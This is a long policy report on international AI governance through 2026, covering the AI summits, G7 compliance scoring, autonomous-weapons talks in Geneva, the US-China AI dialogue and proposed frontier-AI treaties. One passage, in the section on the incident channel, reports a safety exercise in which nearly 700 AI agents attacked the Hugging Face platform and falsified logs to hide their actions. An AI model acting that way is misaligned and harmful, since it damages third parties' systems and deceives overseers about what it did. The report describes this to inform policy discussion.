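Georgia has signed both treaties, which suggests that its government sees no serious conflict between them. It is a better test of the Council of Europe convention than Norway or Switzerland because human rights groups say the Georgian authorities have used facial recognition to identify and fine protesters. If Georgia ratified the convention and then restricted this practice, the convention might have had an effect. But the government could claim the national security exemption, and the Conference of the Parties could do little more than ask questions. A protester would probably have a better chance with the European Court of Human Rights, which can already hear complaints against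 Georgia.

WAICO has less to enforce than the Council of Europe convention, but it may have more benefits to withhold from members. A government that left the convention would lose some reputation, while one that left WAICO could also lose equipment or training its ministries had come to depend on. China could use that dependence to apply pressure, much as the IMF can hold back part of a loan. For instance, it could require members to adopt certain security standards or keep dangerous models off the shared machines in return for computing power. China has shown no sign so far of planning this, and countries that joined to escape American conditions might not welcome Chinese ones.

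## AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The two AI treaties barely affect companies that develop frontier AI. Governments have dealt with these companies' models mainly at a series of summits, each of which ended in a non-binding declaration. The first four took place at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in New Delhi (February 2026).

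### Who signed and who refused

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that AI should be safe, trustworthy and "human-centric". They also promised to identify the risks of frontier AI together and to support international research on them, but each government remained free to choose its own rules. The next day, a smaller group without China went further. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to cooperate on testing new models.

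Governments made more specific promises six months later. In the declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU supported creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced models, and said they would build networks between the institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They aimed to define when a frontier model's risk would count as severe and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of a model that helps someone build biological or chemical weapons. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) adds models that evade human oversight, and notes that China attended the ministers'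 meeting but did not join the statement. China appears to have given no public reason.

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, and its statement dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and the public interest. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries as signatories, plus the EU and the African Union. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. It signed separate texts on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American position. The United States published no formal explanation. Vice President JD Vance warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just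 as it was taking off, and he criticised European rules in particular.

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports endorsements from 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The declaration covers seven subjects, including economic growth, science and wider access to AI. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

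The New Delhi declaration was easy for the Trump administration to accept. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI, and the declaration gave them no such control. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated before the summit described the guidelines it promoted as "voluntary and non-binding", and Vikaspedia lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's principles. So although the number of endorsers tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, governments made fewer promises that anyone could check.

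### What became of the specific promises

Governments made four promises in this period that are specific enough to check. Three come from the summits, and the fourth concerns the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. Companies made separate safety pledges at Seoul, but how well they kept them doesn't show whether governments kept their own promises.

| Undertaking | Made by | Result by late 2026 |
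| --- | --- | --- |
| Support a shared scientific report on advanced AI | Governments at Bletchley | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Build a network of AI safety institutes | Leaders at Seoul | Network of ten members since November 2024, under a new name since December 2025 |
| Prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit | Ministers at Seoul | No joint proposals appear to exist |
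| Develop tools for monitoring the code of conduct | G7 governments | Voluntary reporting system for AI developers since February 2025 |

The report has been the steadiest of these projects. In a statement to the UK Parliament after the Bletchley summit, a minister listed the report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among the summit's results. More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report (2026), and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report informs governments but does not recommend particular policies, so they commit to little by supporting it.

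The thresholds are the clearest failure, since the Paris statement contained none. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, held a public consultation on thresholds in 2024, and several AI companies published their own. The EU's AI Act has one based on the computing power used to train a model, but EU negotiators had settled it before the Seoul meeting. The ministers had only stated an ambition, so nobody could accuse a particular government of breaking its word when the proposals did not appear.

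The network of institutes began work in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its mission statement presented it as a continuation of the Seoul agreement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes announced a joint test of an AI model the same day. The network is a forum for technical staff and cannot require a company to submit a model for testing or a government to act on the results.

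The two leading institutes soon changed their names and part of their work. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies.

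The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later made a similar change to the consortium of more than 280 organisations it had brought together in 2023 to help develop AI safety standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium dropped "safety institute" from its name and took on promoting American AI. It kept working groups on model testing and on chemical and biological security.

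The international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) describes a new emphasis on methods for testing AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the members, still including the United States, met again in Seoul in July 2026 and produced a joint guide to good practice. This fulfils the modest promise leaders made at the Seoul summit to cooperate on research and share good practice, but it falls short of the common safety requirements some may have hoped for.

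### How G7 governments score on AI pledges

No compliance scorecard appears to exist for the four summit declarations. The nearest systematic evidence comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, whose volunteers have assessed G7 leaders' promises every year since 1996. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers only the 20 commitments the group chose from the summit's 148.

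The group gives each government +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for no compliance or for acting against the pledge. It then converts the average to a percentage, where +1 is 100%, 0 is 50% and −1 is 0%. If seven members comply fully and one partially, the average is 7 ÷ 8, or about +0.88, which converts to 94%.

In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) reports average compliance of 92% for the AI pledges assessed up to 2023, compared with 78% for G7 pledges on all subjects. He concludes that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise at summits. But his average is based on only four pledges. Including the three later pledges in the table brings it to about 91%.

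| Summit | AI pledge assessed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 Charlevoix | Training workers for new jobs | 75% |
| 2019 Biarritz | Exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| 2021 Cornwall | Rallying partners around a "human centric" approach to AI | 94% |
| 2023 Hiroshima | One of six pledges, mostly on AI governance and standards | 100% |
| 2024 Apulia | Making AI at work inclusive | 94% |
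| 2025 Kananaskis | Supporting the use of AI by small firms | 88% |
| 2025 Kananaskis | Using AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

None of these pledges limits a dangerous use of AI, and several describe things governments had their own reasons to do. The sample is also so small that one more pledge with a score of 50% would have reduced Kirton's average from 92% to 84%. The group's average for digital policy more broadly is only 74% over 22 pledges, according to *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit.

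The standard for full marks is low. For the 2024 pledge on AI at work, the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required four "strong actions" over eleven months, such as funding research, supporting new AI jobs or working with an international organisation. A large government will usually do four such things in a year even without a pledge. A government that only attended meetings, consulted trade unions and made supportive speeches could still get 50%.

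The United States received full marks for that pledge, so its score does not show that American AI policy changed halfway through the period. The analysts recorded that Trump had repealed the 2023 order on AI and that his administration had withdrawn rules for federal agencies' use of AI. But they judged that these steps did not undo the government's work on inclusion, and gave credit for an April 2025 order on AI education. They also listed up to $458 million in American funding for a South Korean company's chip plant in Indiana, which has little obvious connection with equal opportunities at work.

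The scores also measure compliance, not the effect of the pledge. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) asks analysts to look for new or altered government efforts, but it does not require strict causality between the pledge and the action. A government that fulfils a pledge by chance can count as complying. The manual also lets assessors favour pledges that governments can fulfil within a year and for which information is easy to find. Another rule can lower scores, because a government gets −1 if analysts search everywhere and find no evidence.

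The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) lists a score of 100% for every member of the G20, a group of major economies, on an AI pledge from the 2023 summit. The members include China, Russia, the United States and the EU. They pledged to work together to realise AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. Governments with such different policies could all score 100% only because the pledge required very little.

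The method can still detect failure when leaders promise something definite. At the 2025 summit, they promised to develop a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard. That pledge scored 31%, the lowest of the 20. The Seoul ministers likewise aimed for specific proposals by a specific date, and their aim would probably have scored badly too. This fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that compliance is high mostly because governments choose easy commitments.

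### Reviews of the OECD and Hiroshima texts

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 recommend that governments invest in AI research, prepare workers for change and promote values such as transparency and safety. The OECD tracks their progress in a database of policies from over 70 countries. A count of these policies shows how active a government is, but it ranks a country with ten weak programmes above one with a single strict law. Governments also supply much of the information in the database.

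The principles' influence is easier to see in the wording of later laws. The OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" in November 2023, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention use a definition very close to it. A shared definition makes it easier for companies and regulators to tell which systems the different rules cover. The non-binding principles have therefore shaped binding rules, though only on a point where governments had little reason to disagree.

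The G7's code of conduct, part of the Hiroshima AI Process, requires almost nothing of governments. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models and reporting their limits. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, G7 states agreed in principle to develop ways of holding these organisations accountable. The OECD then worked with those states to build a reporting system, which the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes as a set of questions that organisations answer about their own practices. The governments kept their promise only in a weak form, because developers can decline to report.

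*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* examines G7 members' own AI rules alongside the process's code of conduct, and notes that 49 countries and regions had joined a group of supporters by May 2024. Similarities between those rules and the code would not show that the code changed national policy, because some rules were proposed first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the code existed.

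The same problem affects governments' own accounts of what they have done. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* lists national programmes that fit a 2025 G7 plan to help small firms use AI, including a Canadian one worth $174 million over three years. But it covers both "existing and planned" investments, and any that existed before the summit cannot be a result of it.

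### Whether changes of government emptied the pledges

American policy supports the view that the pledges lost their force under a new government because they were not binding. Joe Biden's administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Within five months of taking office, the Trump administration had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, declined to sign the Paris statement and renamed the US AI Safety Institute, with no visible penalty.

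But governments whose leaders had not changed also lost interest in safety. France endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations under Emmanuel Macron, who then hosted the Paris summit, which turned to other subjects. The Seoul ministers had eight months to agree on thresholds before Trump took office. Trump was president during the G7 summits of 2018 and 2025, yet by Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI pledges in 2018 dealt with risks, compared with eight of 47 in the leaders' AI statement of 2025. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* describes a general shift in 2025 towards innovation, technological independence and competition.

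Britain changed government in July 2024, but the new Labour government was not hostile to AI safety. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and in office it kept the safety institute running. When it declined to sign the Paris text, one of its stated objections was that the text did too little about national security. Refusing to sign a later declaration therefore does not always mean that a government has abandoned earlier ones.

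The opposite view is that the summits produced institutes, shared reports and a common vocabulary that a treaty would have delayed or prevented. The timing supports this, since the network of institutes started six months after the Seoul Declaration, while the Council of Europe's convention took two years to negotiate and is still not in force. The American institute could join the network without a Senate vote. Its successor has stayed in, perhaps because membership requires so little that the Trump administration had no reason to leave.

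Some of these AI safety institutes would probably have been created without the summits. Britain's grew out of a taskforce set up earlier in 2023, and Canada announced funding for its institute a month before the Seoul summit. Like the countries that lifted currency restrictions before accepting the IMF's Article VIII, these governments were partly promising what they already intended to do. South Korea and Australia are better evidence of an effect. South Korea announced its institute at the summit it hosted and opened it in November 2024. Australia joined the international network of institutes without having one and announced its own a year later. In both cases, membership of an international group may have helped officials win support for an institute at home.

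It is harder to show that a treaty would have prevented any of this. The Council of Europe's members were negotiating their convention when the first summit took place, and governments could have set up institutes with or without the convention. The Bletchley declaration does not appear to have displaced any government's proposal at the summit for a binding agreement on frontier AI.

In June 2026, the Trump administration told OpenAI to delay the public release of a new model, GPT-5.6, according to press reports cited in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026). This went further than any of the summit declarations had asked. Officials were reportedly worried about cyberattacks and wanted time to finish their own system for testing models. No international pledge required the delay, and there is no sign that one prompted it. The testing expertise American officials had built up since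 2023 may have helped them, but their own view of the danger seems to have mattered more than which declarations the United States had signed.

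## Military AI: pledges and the dispute over a binding instrument

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, and the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi mostly dealt with companies' models. Governments have discussed military AI elsewhere, making voluntary pledges on its use in general and holding talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The main dispute in those talks is now whether new rules should be legally binding.

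### From about 60 endorsements to 35

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The endorsing states undertake to check that new systems are lawful, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The Pentagon already had rules on most of this, so the declaration required few changes from the United States. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

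The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

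Like the earlier texts, the A Coruña text was not legally binding. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal obligation. Several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint texts. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do.

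These reasons come from a few people at the summit, and most of the governments that stayed out gave no public explanation. The American refusal, however, fits a wider change of policy. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had supported the year before. The resolution only arranged three days of informal talks, but Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the US objection that it could lead to "centralised control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers.

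### What the expert group had agreed

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The Turkish broadcaster A News points out that the operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses the target from a screen is not autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

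Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which has 128 parties. Its rules on weapons are mostly in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. By custom the parties decide everything by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. They adopted the most recent protocol in 2003.

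In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The last phrase meant that the result could be a treaty or a voluntary code. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

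The report's definition of the weapons concerned excludes any case in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the report, states should keep such weapons under responsible human command and set appropriate limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much. The report does not include either of the bans that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants, one on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and the other on weapons that target people.

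### What the November 2026 conference decided

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with this report. Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, join the debate, and the conference never adopted an agenda. Most of the talks took place in private, and they ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

The governments had brought very different proposals. The table follows a Japanese news article based on the conference documents, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

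| Proposal | Intended result | Deadline | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

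In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how Schialer's proposal was weakened. Løvold supports a treaty, but he gives the wording at each stage. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to negotiating a "framework protocol". Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, which the parties would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two o'clock the text left open whether the instrument would be binding, but the experts were still to "negotiate" it, and the text still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. An hour and a half later, the experts were to "elaborate" an instrument, and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

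Under the adopted mandate, the expert group must write by consensus an instrument that specifies how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group must also consider whether the laws need further development. In 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

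The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, because the group will now write the instrument instead of a list of elements. The group also has two years instead of three. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, A News reported. But the experts must agree on their recommendation by consensus, and so must the parties who receive it. A government that opposes a protocol can therefore block it at either stage in 2028 without proposing an alternative.

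### How governments justified their positions

Many countries support a binding instrument, but counts differ. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, lists 130 countries that have backed one at some time. It counted more than 95 during the conference, while Reuters, as cited by Khaama Press, reported about 100.

Austria argued in September that states needed legal clarity and that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine existing law. It also said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing, according to a machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said at a forum described in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) that the technology was spreading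 beyond a few advanced states. He wanted rules to assure governments that restraint would not endanger their security.

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a voluntary text would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

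Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covered these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that humans must keep control, but wanted each state to decide how. Japan had said in 2024 that the world needed "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones, and that every country with the technology had to take part.

Other governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opposed to a binding law, but also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or ready to accept one. The two statements may refer to different stages of the talks. France, for example, was seeking support on the last day for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN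 Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

China said in 2023 that it would support a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons once states agreed on a definition and conditions were "ripe", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. At the September 2026 meeting it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in an AFP report published by The Straits Times as *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

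The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how isolated the opponents are. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a seat, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. A weaker resolution had passed by 156 to 5 a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

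The 163 votes were not all votes for a treaty. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), which a government that wanted a voluntary code could support. That wording and the fact that many UN members are not parties to the CCW probably explain why the resolution had about 60 more supporters than the binding instrument had in Geneva three weeks later.

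### What the resistance reveals

A government that expected to ignore a treaty would have little reason to fight over its legal form. The resistance from the United States and Russia is also puzzling because a protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. By May 2026, for example, 17 of the CCW's 128 parties had not accepted the protocol on blinding lasers. The two governments could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out.

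Their opposition therefore suggests they expected a protocol to harm their interests even if they did not join it. Allies that joined might refuse to take part in operations with autonomous weapons, customers might stop buying such weapons, and critics would have a legal standard to cite. Neither government has given this as its reason, so it remains an inference.

The US record is the best evidence that legal form itself matters. Joe Biden's administration wrote the 2023 declaration and endorsed the REAIM texts, while Donald Trump's refused the one from A Coruña. But the two administrations took the same position on autonomous weapons. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reports that Biden's officials rejected a binding agreement in December 2021 and proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Trump's officials made much the same proposal five years later. Their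 arguments about speed and flexibility are the ones Charles Lipson gave for informal agreements in general. Flexibility also makes a text easy to abandon, and the working paper's reasons do not show whether Washington values that more than being able to revise the text easily.

Some governments objected to the content of the proposed rules as well as their legal form. They fought over what the September report said even though its legal status was unsettled. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted on deleting important paragraphs at the last minute, and Løvold names the United States and Russia as the countries that weakened the text. If they had opposed only a legal obligation, they could have accepted stronger language and argued for a voluntary code later. But they may have expected any strong language to reappear in a draft treaty. Russia's rejection of the phrase "prohibitions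 and restrictions" is clearer evidence that it objected to the content, because by then the draft no longer promised a treaty.

Disagreement over definitions explains less of the dispute over a binding instrument than it once did. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows that the experts had provisionally agreed on most of their description of an autonomous weapon by December 2025. No government blocked the final version.

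Russia calls the CCW the best place for these talks and says moving them would be counterproductive, but it can also block any decision there, which it could not do in the General Assembly. Its conduct in November is hard to interpret. Løvold heard that the Russian delegates had no instructions allowing them to accept negotiations, while campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. One diplomat told AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were standing behind Russia (Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

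Even governments willing to accept limits might hesitate, because compliance would be hard to check. The wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or a computer chose its target, and a software update could shift that choice from one to the other. None of the proposals in Geneva centred on inspections, so a binding protocol would have relied largely on armies to police themselves.

### Treaties made without the military powers

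Supporters of a treaty have twice moved negotiations outside the CCW after failing to get what they wanted there. In 1996 its parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban the mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The negotiators could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. They refused American requests for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and the United States withdrew from the talks. The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in December 1997, when 122 states signed, and took effect in March 1999.

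The events of 2006 more closely resemble those of 2026. That November, a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway began separate talks three months later, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, Adam Bower argued that a treaty can change what governments regard as acceptable conduct even if the strongest states reject it. Non-members, he argued, then adjust some of their policies or feel obliged to justify them. His evidence is mostly what states said and did, so it is better at showing that non-members responded than at measuring how much.

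American policy partly fits this argument. In July 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon decided to stop using its less reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018. In 2014 the Obama administration promised to follow the main rules of the Mine Ban Treaty everywhere except Korea. But the United States had suspended exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so some of its restraint had other causes.

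The restraint also proved easy to reverse. Trump's first administration cancelled the 2018 deadline and relaxed the landmine policy. Biden restored the limits on mines, then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. Some members have also left the treaties. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had left the Mine Ban Treaty by February 2026.

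Both treaties could influence countries that had not joined partly because mines and unexploded bombs stay in the ground, where anyone can find and photograph them. It will usually be harder to prove that a weapon chose its own target. The banned weapons were also losing value to many armies, whereas armies expect autonomous weapons to become more important. A ban on machines that target people might still shame some governments, but they could claim that an operator had been in control.

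Treaty supporters could now ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, or some of them could write a treaty on their own, as Canada and Norway did. A majority of the CCW's parties can also call a conference on a new protocol under Article 8, but that conference would again need consensus if it followed the convention's usual practice. A treaty outside the CCW could contain the bans that Russia struck out in November. But Japan, for example, would then have to choose between staying out and accepting limits that China, North Korea and Russia had not accepted.

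## The United States, China and proposed treaties to limit frontier AI

Two days before the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The two countries had issued a statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, and in September 2026 they planned a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. None of these steps limits the models that American or Chinese companies may build, but several groups of researchers want a treaty that would.

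### What the presidents agreed about weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but it was a political statement, and neither described a way to verify it. The United States had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, so the statement committed Washington to nothing new.

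The Shenzhen understanding would go much further, because Bessent applied it to any major military operation. It is also less well documented. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

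Bessent did not explain how much human involvement would be enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only approve the whole operation. If approving the operation is enough, an army could keep the promise while releasing hundreds of drones that choose their own targets. International law allows states to bind themselves by an oral agreement, but neither government has claimed that this one is binding.

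### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

The plan for an incident channel came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. Each side also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two governments made these political announcements in parallel and had no treaty to ratify.

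The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

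A government can give a useful warning only if it knows what has happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. During a safety exercise that summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing.

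Both governments have reason to want such a channel, since either could mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. But a government that reports an incident reveals that its companies have lost control of a system, and may also reveal what that system can do. Governments will be most tempted to stay silent when the incident involves a military or secret model.

China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade could make the dialogue fragile. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and on 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. China has broken off security talks over other disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American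 weapons sales to Taiwan.

The next exchange was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced whether it took place.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 other countries called in a statement for an international institution for AI. The institution would need American and Chinese support to have much influence over frontier AI, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Their governments disagree on who should run such a body. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Xinhua, said that month that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, while Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

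### Three designs for a limit

Most proposals for a treaty on frontier AI set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in operations (single calculations). Scholefield and colleagues explain that more computation usually produces a more capable model, and that governments can track the chips that perform it. But the thresholds in the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by a common outside estimate.

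Scholefield and colleagues' own conditional AI safety treaty would let developers continue training above its threshold under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable.

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns AI could cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. It would also ban research that brought the world closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

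In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar cap on computation and asks how a treaty should relax it. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed, while some countries less able to develop frontier AI have not.

| | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is limited | Training above a threshold requires oversight | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Computation used to train a model |
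| Why a state would join | Competition could otherwise lead states to neglect safety | Superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever built it | Fear of AI comparable to the fear of nuclear war in the 1960s |
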